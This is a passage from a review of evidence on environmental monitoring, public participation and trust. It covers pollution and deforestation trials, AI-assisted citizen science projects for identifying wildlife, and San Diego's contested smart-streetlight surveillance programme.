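The main difference from China may be how specific the posts were rather than how many people read them, since the ordinary Weibo posts also got hardly any likes. Each of those posts named a factory that had broken a pollution limit and tagged the office responsible for inspecting it. A post saying that Kanpur's air is bad today doesn't identify a polluter. The satellite data can't easily support anything more specific, because the forecast covers squares about 40 kilometres wide and smooths out local hot spots. The forecast can also overestimate pollution,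 especially during extreme episodes.

The planned full trial would cover more than 1,000 cities and send alerts to officials, regulators, charities, journalists and citizens. That many cities would let the researchers test whether alerts work better where governments are accountable to voters or a free press. But if posts still get only about 39 views each, a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about what happens when people know about pollution, because few people would know about it.

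### Paying villagers to check satellite alerts

Governments in the Amazon have satellite systems that detect lost tree cover, but the alerts often don't reach people living in the forest. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested a programme in Peru that passed the alerts on to these communities. Of the trials in this section, theirs is the closest to AI environmental monitoring, since a computer reads the images and people on the ground then check what it found.

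The researchers worked with indigenous federations and a charity, Rainforest Foundation US, in 76 communities in the Napo and Amazon basins. They drew lots in front of the federation leaders, so everyone could see why 39 communities got the programme and 37 did not. Each chosen community selected three monitors, who learned to use a mapping app, received the alerts every month and were paid for a monthly patrol. The community then decided for itself whether to confront the loggers, call the authorities or do nothing.

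In the first year, communities with the programme lost on average 8.4 hectares less forest than the others, a reduction of 52%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more, so the programme may have had no effect. In the second year the estimated reduction fell to 3.3 hectares and was even less certain. A government campaign against coca growing may have protected forest in some of the comparison communities that year, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

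The reduction in forest loss came from communities that were already losing a lot of forest. In the half with the most past loss, the estimated first-year reduction was 22 hectares. The other half had little loss to prevent and showed no benefit. The researchers found no sign that loggers had moved to neighboring areas, though this estimate was also imprecise.

The programme also changed whom residents saw as in charge of the forest. In the survey a year later, 91% of people in the monitored communities could name at least one monitor, and the share who named the monitors as the authority over the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than elsewhere. People in the monitored communities became less keen on protecting the forest together, though Slough and colleagues had expected the opposite. Residents offered less money for patrols (a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations) and relied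 less on assemblies and group patrols for information (about 0.33). The researchers attribute this to paid monitors taking over a job that residents had been leaving to one another.

That may have been a sensible division of labour, since unpaid patrols suffered from free riding and attendance at community assemblies did not drop. But it leaves the community dependent on three people and whoever pays them. Outsiders do most of the logging, but community leaders said these outsiders often have undisclosed deals with particular families, so a monitor who follows an alert may discover that a neighbour is involved.

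The trial tested satellite alerts, training, phones and payments as one package, so it can't show how much the alerts contributed. Earlier research that the paper cites found no evidence that alert systems reduce deforestation by themselves. The monitors got better at finding damage over the months, filing more reports per kilometre without walking further. They could have learned that from the alerts or from walking the forest.

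### Community monitoring in six countries

The Peruvian trial was one of six that researchers designed to be comparable. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues pooled the results from 747 communities in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. Each programme trained local people to monitor a shared resource and report back, and most did not use satellites.

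| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Logging by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
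| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

Together, the trials show that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource (p < 0.005). People in the monitored communities also knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it. Like Peru's, the other single-country estimates are noisy, so the evidence for community monitoring comes mostly from the pooled estimate.

Purohit's brief of the same title, which summarises the trials for the research network EGAP, reports that in five countries at least 80% of the communities monitored in every quarter of the year. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number dropped during the year. The partner organisation there had a weaker local presence, and the water-level sensors didn't work in every village.

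The trials also tested whether monitoring made people more willing to protect the resource themselves. On average it did not, though willingness rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. Purohit says the researchers attribute this difference to the institutions each place already had. An agency can't count on monitoring to make citizens more active, even when it protects the forest.

### Scoring environmental decisions

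In all these experiments, people watched, reported or complained. None of them tested the effect of giving the public a share in an official decision. Researchers can rarely run that experiment, because few agencies would let them choose at random who helps to write a river plan. The best available substitute is to compare many past decisions.

In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) describe their team's use of a method called a case survey. They collected 307 published case studies of public environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies, some with a lot of public involvement and some with little. Coders read each study and scored it using the same detailed scheme. Three of the scores describe how participatory the process was.

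| Dimension | What the coders judged | What a high score might look like in monitoring (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | How intensively participants and organisers exchanged information | Officials and farmers go through last winter's false flags together |
| Power delegation | How far participants could shape the decision | A residents' panel can change the flag threshold |
| Representation | How wide a range of groups took part | Farmers, anglers and families with wells all have seats |

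Suppose a case study describes a river authority that held six evening meetings with farmers and anglers, let them redraft one chapter of its plan and kept the final say. The coders might score communication high, power delegation in the middle and representation fairly low, because nobody spoke for the towns downstream. They would also score how strongly the finished plan protected the river. With hundreds of cases scored this way, a regression (a statistical method that estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant) can show which features are associated with more protective decisions.

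A later analysis by the same team, covering 305 cases, found that all three dimensions were linked to stronger environmental provisions in plans, permits and agreements. Power delegation was the most stable predictor. Communication was less reliable, as more intensive exchange was associated with stronger provisions on conservation but not on environmental health.

The most likely reason power delegation has a strong effect is that it is closest to what the researchers measured. An agency can listen to people for a year and still publish the plan it drafted before the first meeting, but if participants can write part of the text, it will include their views. This explanation fits Arnstein's ladder, which ranks schemes by this kind of power. Communication may help more with a conservation plan, because local people may know where the otters live, than with a safe limit for nitrate, which depends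 on medical evidence that discussion won't change. The analysis doesn't test either explanation.

Participants' own views on the environment also strongly predicted the result, although the link varied considerably with context. So it matters who receives the power, because a panel of anglers and a panel of quarry owners could score the same on delegation and write very different plans.

Agencies' intentions could distort the comparison. An agency that already wants a strong plan may be more willing to share power over it, and the plan's strength would then be wrongly attributed to participation. The team controlled for the agency's goals, and the links remained. But coders had to judge those goals from case studies that other people had written for other purposes, so the control is unlikely to be perfect. The cases also come from published work, and a consultation that changed nothing is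 less likely to be published.

### What the two designs can show

Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the Chinese result to other causes, but the experiment tested only one kind of complaint in one country over eight months. The case comparison covers 22 countries and examines shared decisions, which matter more for theories of participation, but its causal claims depend on how well the team identified and measured other factors that might strengthen a plan. The two studies don't contradict each other because they hardly overlap. The volunteers in China had no say over the limits, monitors or penalties, and the case comparison did not count violations.

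Most of these studies also chose outcomes that say little about trust.

| Study | Main outcome | Closest thing to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Buntaine and colleagues | Violations and emissions | None |
| IGC pilot | Views, likes and replies | None |
| Peruvian forest trial | Forest loss | Whom people see as the forest's authority |
| Six-country trials | Use of the resource | Satisfaction with the resource |
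| Case survey | Strength of decisions | Trust among participants, as a possible cause of learning |

The case survey treats trust as something participants bring to a process. Newig and colleagues expected participants to learn more when they already trusted each other and the officials. They also expected learning to produce better decisions, but none of their three measures of learning (discussion, growth in knowledge and skill, and new information in the final decision) significantly predicted how well the decision protected the environment once the other features were in the model.

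Plummer, Dzyundzyak and colleagues (2017), in *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?*, surveyed 66 people involved in running four biosphere reserves, two in Canada and two in Sweden. People who had joined in more activities reported learning more, and those who reported learning more rated the results more highly. Reserve managers had suggested whom to invite, and every answer came from the same questionnaire, so enthusiasts may have given high ratings throughout. People can also be pleased with what they learned from a process that did not improve the decision. An agency that surveys its participants will find out whether they were pleased, but may never check whether the decision improved.

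Direct evidence on trust comes from a much smaller comparison. *Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) reports that participation increased trust and knowledge of sustainable water management in three cases. The most effective plans came from the process with two-way dialogue, good facilitation and voluntary commitments by the participants. Three cases can show that participation and growing trust go together in some places, but not how often, or whether trust would have grown anyway as people got to know each other.

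### Applying the results to AI monitoring

In China, citizens' complaints reduced violations even though emissions readings were already public. Complaints may well have the same effect where AI monitoring results are public, so an agency that only posts its model's flags online may be missing part of the benefit. The Chinese result may not carry over, however, because complaints worked there through regulators' fear of unrest, which officials in Ireland or Wisconsin don't share to the same degree. Elections and press coverage might put similar pressure on officials in democracies, but nobody has run the experiment there.

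The reliability of the data is a bigger obstacle. China's monitors measure pollutants directly in the chimney, yet only 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations in the raw readings remained after graduate students checked them. Some of the others were false alarms from equipment that kept running after production stopped. Part of the drop may also come from the counting rule, which merged violations on consecutive days. A model that detects manure from space provides less direct evidence. If volunteers had publicly posted all 533 flags from the Wisconsin trial, 522 of the posts would have concerned fields where the department never established a clear breach.

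The Chinese experiment reduced this risk by checking each violation before anyone complained. The Peruvian trial offers another way, which is to send alerts first to people who can walk to the site. This suits a community watching its own forest for outsiders, but it would suit Wisconsin less well, because the person best placed to check there is either the farmer or a neighbour hostile to him.

The case survey's result on power delegation needs the most care when applied to monitoring models. The researchers scored decisions by how strongly they protected the environment, which makes sense for a river plan. In a monitoring model, a stronger decision would mean a lower threshold, which also produces more false flags. If a panel of committed environmentalists chose a lower threshold, a study of this kind would count it as a success. The farmers who received the extra letters would not, and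 a study that also counted false flags might support their view. The agency can also change a threshold in an afternoon, unlike a plan, so a panel that helped choose it would need some right to be consulted again.

The Chinese volunteers also complained about the plants assigned to them by lottery, whether these stood beside a wealthy suburb or a poor village. Ordinary complaints depend on who has the time, confidence and phone signal to make them. If regulators act on the violations that attract the most attention, inspectors would still go mainly where people know how to complain, even if satellites monitored every factory equally.

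## Studies of volunteers who work alongside AI

In the Chinese and Peruvian trials, people acted on what machines had detected. In many wildlife projects, volunteers also supply the data by sending in photographs or sound recordings. A model helps to label these, and the labels then train the model. Researchers have studied how accurate the results are and what volunteers learn in environmental monitoring with AI, but most of the research on trust covers citizen science without AI.

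### Where AI enters a project

When a user uploads a photograph to Pl@ntNet, an app for identifying plants, an AI model proposes possible species. Users vote on the identification, the platform combines their votes into one label, and the labelled photographs train the model. *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024) also explores ways to count the model's prediction as a vote, partly to control data quality.

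This arrangement can make one error look like several independent opinions. Suppose the model mistakes a rare orchid for a common one, and two beginners accept the suggestion because it looks right. If the model also has a vote, the platform counts three votes for the wrong species and then trains the model on the result. An expert who happens to review the record can correct it.

*Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) describes AI tools on Zooniverse, a platform where volunteers classify images for researchers. Some use a model to remove uninteresting images before volunteers see them, or to determine when an image needs no more classifications. Another sets up active learning, in which software selects the images that would most improve the model and volunteers label them. The model then handles the uninteresting images, leaving the harder ones to volunteers.

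Camera traps take a lot of pictures of moving grass, so using AI to filter out empty images saves volunteers tedious work. It also means nobody sees the animals the model misses. Volunteers who get only the hard images may find the task more interesting, but beginners lose the easy images of foxes and squirrels they could have practised on.

### Accuracy with and without AI

MammalWeb is a British project whose volunteers set up camera traps and identify the animals in the pictures. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, compared labels from three sources for the same 4,849 sequences (bursts of images from one trigger of a camera): volunteers with MammalWeb accounts, visitors who used touch screens at a Newcastle museum in 2019 without signing up, and an existing AI model for British mammals. The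 researchers treated experts' labels as correct. In the table, "consensus" means the species with the most votes.

| Source of the label | Correct |
|---|---|
| Registered volunteers, average of single labels | 94% |
| First registered volunteer to label the sequence | 95% |
| Registered volunteers' consensus | 97% |
| Museum visitors, average of single labels | 55% |
| Museum visitors' consensus | 71% |
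| AI model | 78% |
| First registered volunteer, where the AI agreed (3,676 sequences) | 96% |
| Museum visitors' consensus, where the AI agreed (1,713 sequences) | 98% |

The last row has the highest figure but covers only about a third of the sequences. If a crowd of passers-by and a moderately accurate model agree on a species, the picture is probably an easy one. The result is still useful because a project could accept those labels and send the remaining sequences to its experienced volunteers.

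The model added very little for registered volunteers. Requiring the AI to agree with the first volunteer raised accuracy from 95% to 96% and left 1,173 sequences unsettled. Judging by the rounded figures, the volunteer was right about roughly nine out of ten of those, so an expert reviewing them all would mostly be checking correct labels.

The model had done much better in earlier tests, with a mean average precision (a standard score for such models) of 0.976. Sharpe and colleagues attributed the drop to pictures from many sites that were missing from its training data. The model also had no category for several animals in the pictures, including stoats and brown hares.

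The touch screens let museum visitors take part without an account, a computer or much time, but visitors were less accurate than registered volunteers. A consensus needed twelve visitor votes to have a 95% chance of being right, compared with six votes from registered volunteers. Visitors had not sought out the task, and some were presumably more interested in the dinosaur cast on display at the time.

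Despite the paper's title, the study can't show whether AI makes volunteers more accurate, because the researchers combined the labels afterwards. Testing that requires showing people the model's answer. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024) did so in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, using an online training tool for identifying bumblebees. The tool shows a photograph, a key of visible features such as the sequence of stripes, and a list of species. In 2020 the team added the model's three most likely species. When a user selects a feature, the software replaces any suggestion that lacks it with the next most likely species that has it. The user can submit any species on the list, including one the model ranked low, and then learns whether the answer was right.

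The study used an easy set of 49 photographs, mostly of common species, and a difficult set of 35 that covered 21 of Britain's 22 species. Working alone, people correctly identified 64.4% of the easy set and 46.7% of the difficult set, while the model alone scored 58.5% and 45.4%. With the model's suggestions, people's accuracy rose by a reported 3.8% on the easy set and 12.5% on the difficult one. Bad suggestions seem to have done little harm, since people scored 59% with or without them on the ten difficult photographs where the model's top three left out the right species.

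The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The team replaced one version of the tool with the other instead of assigning people to versions at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill. The AI version had only 48 of the 849 users on the easy set and 62 of the 105 on the difficult one. The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper divides the difficult set into two groups of photographs and reports accuracy without AI as 50% on one and 59% on the other, but 46.7% overall. An ordinary average would fall between 50% and 59%.

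### Whether volunteers learn

Sharma and colleagues also conclude that volunteers learned better with the AI as a partner, because they gave more correct answers while its suggestions were on the screen and took about as long over each photograph as before. But correct answers could also come from copying the suggestions. To find out whether people have learned anything, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

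Pankiv and Kloetzer (2024), in *Does Using Artificial Intelligence in Citizen Science Support Volunteers' Learning?*, tested learning separately. They randomly divided computer science students who knew nothing about ornithology into three groups. One group used eBird, an app for recording birds, and identified the species themselves. Another used Merlin, an app from the same Cornell University laboratory that identifies birds from photographs or sounds, and the third was a control group. Everyone took a test of bird knowledge before and after.

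Even a short time on the project significantly improved the students' knowledge of familiar local birds, and the eBird group scored higher than the Merlin group on the final test. Because the students were randomly assigned, this is much better evidence about learning than the bumblebee study. But the trial was brief and the participants were computer science students. People who join a bird project because they love birds might use Merlin to check their own guesses rather than to replace them.

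The two tools also involve users to different degrees. Merlin can simply name the bird, while the bumblebee tool makes suggestions, prompts people to look for stripes, gives tips on telling similar species apart and corrects mistakes. So AI may well hinder learning in one design and help it in another. The bumblebee team could check whether its tool helps by hiding the suggestions on a random fifth of the photographs and comparing users' scores on those photographs with the scores of people who had never seen suggestions.

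Improving their identification skills is one of the main reasons people record wildlife. Those skills also matter to the monitoring, because experienced volunteers label the training data and notice when a model is wrong. If beginners never acquire these skills, a project may have plenty of records in ten years but few people who can check them. Wuttke and colleagues fear a similar dependency when governments lay off their human experts.

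Merlin's identifications need checking. The American Ornithological Society's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* gives the result of one comparison in its title, and Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* explains how the app's errors can affect eBird. When a birdwatcher enters a species that only Merlin detected, the record looks like a human sighting. Attaching the recording gives eBird's reviewers something to check and supplies training data for Merlin. The eBird team has issued guidelines on this, but beginners may not know that such a record needs supporting evidence.

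### When the app is wrong

The Sound of Denmark, a University of Copenhagen project, asked people to record and map the sounds around them. Volunteers used a phone app in which an AI system tried to name the source of each sound, and they could suggest a different source before submitting the recording. They contributed more than 11,000 recordings.

In *Entangled responsibility*, Gommesen (2025) studied the project's communication with its volunteers. He had helped develop the app, and he drew on 160 emails, 40 Facebook posts, 30 threads from the app's forum and the pensioner's diary. Wrong labels from the AI confused volunteers, and one gave up on automatic labelling and labelled sounds by hand.

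If the labels were often wrong, that volunteer was right to rely on them less. The switch also helped the project, because a label that a person has thought about is more useful as training data than one that repeats the model's guess. But it made more work for the volunteer, and other people might have concluded that they, rather than the model, were misidentifying the sounds.

This kind of study can show how a problem arises but not how common it is, because it includes people who care enough to complain in emails and forum posts but misses those who delete the app after a few wrong labels without complaining. Volunteers can also object to AI on principle, as users of the wildlife platform iNaturalist have done.

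The studies of AI in citizen science measured different outcomes, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

| Study | Accuracy | Learning | Motivation | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe and colleagues | Measured against experts' labels | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |
| Sharma and colleagues | Measured against experts' labels | Inferred from accuracy with the AI's help | Indirect signs, such as time per photograph | Indirect sign: few users turned the AI off |
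| Pankiv and Kloetzer | Not the main outcome | Measured with tests before and after | Suggested that AI may improve retention | Not the main outcome |
| Gommesen | Volunteers' complaints about wrong labels | Not tested | Described from messages and a diary | Described from messages |

More than 80% of identifications on the AI version of the bumblebee tool came from people who had left the suggestions on. They may have trusted the model, or they may just never have changed the setting. Sharma and colleagues did not tell users how accurate the model was, so users had little basis for deciding how much to trust it. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of researchers in both fields, lists measures of trust, long-term studies of engagement and AI that non-experts can understand among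 the things the field still lacks.

### How officials come to trust volunteers' records

Volunteers' records have little effect on environmental policy unless officials believe them. Sweden's Artportalen, a database of wildlife sightings that amateur birdwatchers started and anyone can now add to, holds more than 80 million observations. Officials use these observations when they decide on matters such as logging, roads and building permits, because Swedish law protects certain species wherever they occur.

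For *Making particularity travel* (2022), Kasperowski and Hagen held eighteen interviews with Swedish officials, some of them follow-ups, and workshops with the system's developers to find out how a single sighting becomes grounds for a decision. Officials typically start with a map covered in dots and filter out species that the law doesn't protect. They then check whether the sighting concerns a species on the red list, the official list of threatened species. Exact coordinates and a photograph count in a record's favour. A fifteen-year-old sighting means very little for a bird but more for a moss, which is likely to still be where someone found it.

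Expert committees validate the records for some species, and these committees are best developed for birds. When doubts remain, an official often contacts the observer. Kasperowski and Hagen conclude that much of the trust depends on personal relations within a core group, although the software and lists make those relations easier.

The system therefore favours people whom officials already know. A newcomer's record of a rare fungus may be just as good as a veteran's, but the official has less reason to act on it. This is probably both unfair and sensible, since an observer's track record is evidence about the next sighting.

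Officials also have a practical reason to be selective. One told the researchers that if they followed the species protection rules to the letter, "we would have to close Sweden down". There are so many records that doubting some of them keeps the work manageable. An official who doubts a sighting may have weighed the evidence or may be trying to avoid an argument with a forest owner, and interviews with officials are not a good way to find out which.

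Volunteers also decide how far to trust the system. Birdwatching clubs and individuals sometimes keep sightings of very sensitive species out of Artportalen, or leave out the correct coordinates, to keep the locations secret. They evidently think the system's access restrictions don't protect these species well enough. Withholding this information makes the data worse, but it may benefit species such as eagles.

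The Swedish study covers data that volunteers collected without machine learning. AI could upset the arrangement it describes, because phoning an observer helps only if the observer made the identification. If an app told two similar mosses apart, asking the observer how it was done would not help an official check the result. A photograph would then matter more than the observer's reputation, which might help newcomers, since their pictures are as easy to check as anyone else's.

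The general public seems to have mixed feelings about research by volunteers. Momme, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,035 German internet users that compared citizen science with research by institutions. People saw citizen science as well-meaning and socially responsible, but it also challenged their ideas about who can do science and what counts as expertise. People may therefore credit an agency that uses volunteers' data with good intentions but still doubt its findings.

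### Whether taking part raises trust in science

Organisers often hope that volunteering will increase people's trust in science. Surveys that compare volunteers with other people can't show whether it does, and their results conflict.

Bedessem, Dozières and colleagues, in *Science knowledge and trust in science in biodiversity citizen science projects*, surveyed 1,199 people in France, 586 of whom belonged to a biodiversity project. Taking part in a project was associated with trust in more aspects of science than education was. In the United States, Joyner, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Americans’ multidimensional relationship with science*, analysed answers that 1,854 people gave in 2021. People who had taken part in citizen science were more likely than others to say that science is valuable to society but less likely to find it credible, though both links were weak.

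People with jobs in science and engineering also rated the credibility of science lower, so contact with research may make people more critical of it. Volunteers who see how often measurements go wrong could well value science while doubting individual results. That would be a reasonable form of trust, but a survey with only one general question would miss it. The American data are also hard to interpret because many people who reported a single project seem to have counted the survey itself.

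*Citizen Science and Trust in Contested Environmental Contexts* (Vegt and Hessels, 2026) reports on a Dutch project that combined a survey of 763 people with case studies of three local groups measuring things such as air quality and noise. Taking part was closely linked to trust in the particular project, its methods and the people in it, but did not automatically bring more trust in science generally. Trust also depended on whether scientists and policymakers recognised the citizens' data.

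Joyner and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether taking part changes people's views of science or attracts people who already think well of it. In their survey, participants were more likely to have degrees and far more likely to work in science or engineering, which suggests that self-selection plays a large part.

Dropout can also distort the results. In an invented example, 100 people join a river-monitoring project, 20 with a trust score of 3 out of 7 and 80 with a score of 5.5, which gives an average of 5. The 20 with the lower score drop out after a few weeks. At the end of the year the organisers survey those who remain, find an average of 5.5 and report that trust has risen by half a point, although nobody's opinion has changed. To avoid this, researchers have to compare the same individuals before and after and follow up those who left.

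A few studies follow people over time. German researchers working on nuclear waste disposal set up a Citizens' Working Group whose members attended workshops, conferences and excursions for several years. *A transdisciplinary approach to nuclear waste management* reports that, in regular follow-up surveys, members' trust in the researchers rose as they learned more, including about the uncertainties. One member said, "I don't worry so much any longer." This is encouraging, but the group was small, had no comparison group and spent far more time with scientists than a volunteer who photographs ponds. Members may also have absorbed the researchers' view of the risks along with the facts, in which case their increased trust is weak evidence that the waste plans deserve it.

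*Impacts of citizen science on trust between stakeholders and trust in science* (Vegt, Elberse and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in parts of the Netherlands where livestock farmers and their neighbours distrusted each other over smells and air pollution. Farmers, residents and the municipality measured the air together, and the researchers interviewed participants before and after. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that direct collaboration can build trust. Of these studies, it comes closest to the situation in Wisconsin, where a farmer and the family below his field might disagree about what a satellite image shows. But the hardest cases, people who refuse to sit down with their neighbours, wouldn't have joined.

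Studying students partly avoids self-selection, because they sign up for a course and not for a citizen science project. Lab Manager's *Citizen Science Participation Increases Trust in Science, Study Shows* describes a University of Florida study in which students in an introductory entomology class came to trust science more after taking part in such projects. The class alone may have raised their trust, since scientists also taught them for a whole term.

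### Experiments on participation and trust

A few experiments have avoided the problem of self-selection by assigning people at random. In *From participation to trust?*, Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller (2025) gave 725 online participants different levels of involvement in designing a science article. Those who took an active part thought the scientist more benevolent and honest, but not more expert, and they did not find the article more credible.

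If this holds for monitoring, involving people would improve their opinion of an agency's motives more than their opinion of its competence. That would help an agency that farmers suspect of acting in bad faith more than one whose model keeps mistaking shrubs for manure. This seems right, since being asked for your opinion is no evidence that a model works. However, helping to design an article for a few minutes is a very light form of participation. People who spent a winter checking flags might learn a good deal about competence, and their opinion of it could rise or fall.

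Sorensen and Jordan, in *Framing impacts on citizen science data collection and participant outcomes*, paid online workers to record seasonal changes in trees and randomly called them either "citizen scientists" or "volunteers" for the same task. Those called citizen scientists were significantly more likely to finish and submitted better data. The two groups' answers about trust in science, scientific practice and motivation also began to diverge afterwards. Because everyone took part, the experiment tests the effect of the name and can't show the effect of participation. The workers were also paid, which Sorensen and Jordan chose so that everyone would have the same motive.

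Germany's Trust in Citizen Science project, which ran from November 2023 to October 2026, studied trust among volunteers, researchers and the general public. TU Braunschweig's *Trust in Citizen Science (TiCS)* lists its research questions, including how trust changes within projects. The experiment with 1,035 internet users was part of this work. OeAD's *Citizen Science Engagement in the Spotlight of a European Trust Study* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the team invited current and former volunteers across Europe to complete a survey, with results due that autumn. Including former volunteers is an improvement because the survey can reach some of those who left disappointed. But a one-time survey relies on people's memory of how much they used to trust science, and people who quit in annoyance are unlikely to respond, even for a chance to win a 50-euro gift card.

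A stronger design would use a waiting list. If 400 people signed up for a project, for example, the organisers could let a random 200 start at once, ask the others to wait three months, and survey everyone at the start and again just before the second group began. Both groups wanted to join, so a difference between them at the end would come from taking part. Researchers have already adapted this design to study learning in citizen science. A project with an identification app could also switch on the AI's suggestions for a random half of those who start at once. This would show whether working with the AI changes how much people trust the project, as well as how many birds they identify correctly.

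## Cases in which monitoring met resistance

People in an experiment can do little more than give monitoring a low rating, but outside one they can quit, crowd into council meetings or smash cameras. The four conflicts in this section were over streetlights in San Diego, an AI grant to the wildlife platform iNaturalist, satellite checks on European farms, and cameras in an Indian tiger reserve. They differ in what the organisers disclosed and when, who decided, how people resisted and what changed. iNaturalist and the farm checks are environmental monitoring with AI. San Diego's system began as an environmental project and became a police one, and the harm in India came from the people using the cameras.

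### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016, San Diego's Environmental Services Department asked the city council to approve thousands of energy-saving streetlights, many with sensors to count cars and pedestrians. General Electric offered a $30 million loan, which the city would repay over 13 years from its energy savings. According to Voice of San Diego, a local news site, the hearings took only a few minutes, and council members mostly discussed the interest rate and maintenance. Nobody asked about a page in their packet that listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" beside "Parking".

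So the city had disclosed the possibility, though finding it would have taken patience. Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, add that the contract covered data collection for public safety and gave the vendor ownership of the processed data. They call the episode "No subterfuge, just surrender." Officials gave residents a more positive account in a fact sheet, the City of San Diego's *San Diego’s SMART City Program* (2018), which tied the sensors to the city's Climate Action Plan and promised that they would collect no personally identifiable information. Officials wrote that the sensors could "see, hear and feel the heartbeat of a city" but did not use the word "camera".

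In 2018, detectives investigating a killing noticed that one of the lights overlooked the scene. From August of that year, police regularly took video from the network. The department wrote its own rules for this and posted them online in March 2019. More than two years after the council's vote, officials met residents to explain the cameras. Two council members who had voted for the lights, Scott Sherman and Chris Cate, learned of the police access from a Voice of San Diego reporter. Cate recalled that when he asked about surveillance at a briefing, staff assured him that police couldn't get the raw video.

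The limits on police use were also looser than they sounded. The City of San Diego's *Smart Streetlights* (2019) fact sheet restricted requests for video to investigations of serious crimes. The City of San Diego's *Smart Streetlights* (2019) slides for a public meeting that September list 164 cases in about a year, including 35 homicides or attempted homicides, but also 11 cases of vandalism. One case was illegal dumping, the closest to an environmental purpose. In May and June 2020, officers accessed the footage at least 35 times over five days in connection with Black Lives Matter protests.

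The sensors had been justified as a source of traffic and environmental data, but they produced little of it. Planetizen (2020), a planning news site, reported that only about a dozen of the 3,000 streetlights were producing information.

Published accounts give very different numbers for the size of the network, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it most likely counts |
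|---|---|
| 8,000 | All the new LED lights in the project, with or without sensors |
| 4,200 | Sensor units in the full plan, which the city expected to finish in summer 2020 |
| About 4,000 | The same plan, rounded, in Goodman and Paul's account |
| 3,000 to 3,200 | Lights with working or installed sensors by 2019 and 2020 |
| 500 | Cameras in the separate system that the council approved in 2023 |

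Opponents organised quickly once they knew about the cameras. Dozens of community groups formed the TRUST SD Coalition, which brought together civil rights, immigrant and privacy organisations and people who understood the technology. In January 2020, a council committee unanimously rejected the city's draft policy on streetlight data and asked for broader rules on surveillance. That July, according to the preamble of a City of San Diego ordinance, coalition members returned with a draft law of their own.

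San Diego's mayor ordered the network off in September 2020, but the city couldn't shut it down because General Electric had sold the system to a Florida company, Ubicquia, and the cameras shared their power supply with the lights. Marx recounts in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”* that Ubicquia's chief executive offered to write a software switch, but wanted the city to pay for earlier work before the shutdown went ahead. The city eventually cut the internet connection. A spokesperson told Wray (2020), in *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation*, that the lights could no longer transmit data. But until the equipment decayed, the cameras kept recording, and police with a warrant could still collect footage by hand within five days.

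### Oversight after the shutdown

The council backed the coalition's idea unanimously in November 2020. After a long review by city employees' unions, including the police union, it adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology ordinance in August 2022. Under this law, a department that wants a surveillance tool must publish an impact report and a use policy, submit them to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board, and get the council's approval. It must then report on the tool and seek renewal every year.

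The city soon loosened the rules. In 2023 the council gave departments three more years to report on their surveillance technology (StateScoop, *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*). In January 2024 it voted 6–2 for larger changes. Courthouse News reports that these included exemptions for security cameras at public facilities, a police database that US border officials can also use, and city staff on federal task forces. EFF, a digital rights group whose allies had campaigned for the law, called what remained "partly defanged".

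The first big test came while that loosening was under way. In April 2023, a month after the board began work, police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with automated licence plate readers, which use AI to log every passing vehicle. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, a draft memo written for the board's vote, police did not name the camera vendor, again Ubicquia, until 30 May. They had not named the maker of the plate readers or provided any contract. They also did not fully explain why the council district with the second-fewest crimes was due to get the third-most devices. The memo adds that residents were still paying interest on the loan for the defunct network.

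The board advised San Diego's city council to reject the cameras and plate readers. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* reports that in August 2023 the council approved the cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3. The majority argued that the city had followed its own process. On Arnstein's ladder this is placation, in which citizens advise and officials decide.

For nearly three weeks from late December 2023, a wrong setting in the new system let other Californian police agencies search San Diego's plate data. Tamrat, a reporter for the newspaper Voice & Viewpoint, puts the number of unauthorised accesses at almost 13,000, but the police department stated in its annual report for 2024 that there had been none. In the minutes of its November 2025 meeting, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) found that both the police and Flock Safety, which supplied the plate readers,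 were breaking the ordinance. It recommended that the city stop using Flock's system, but a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the advice.

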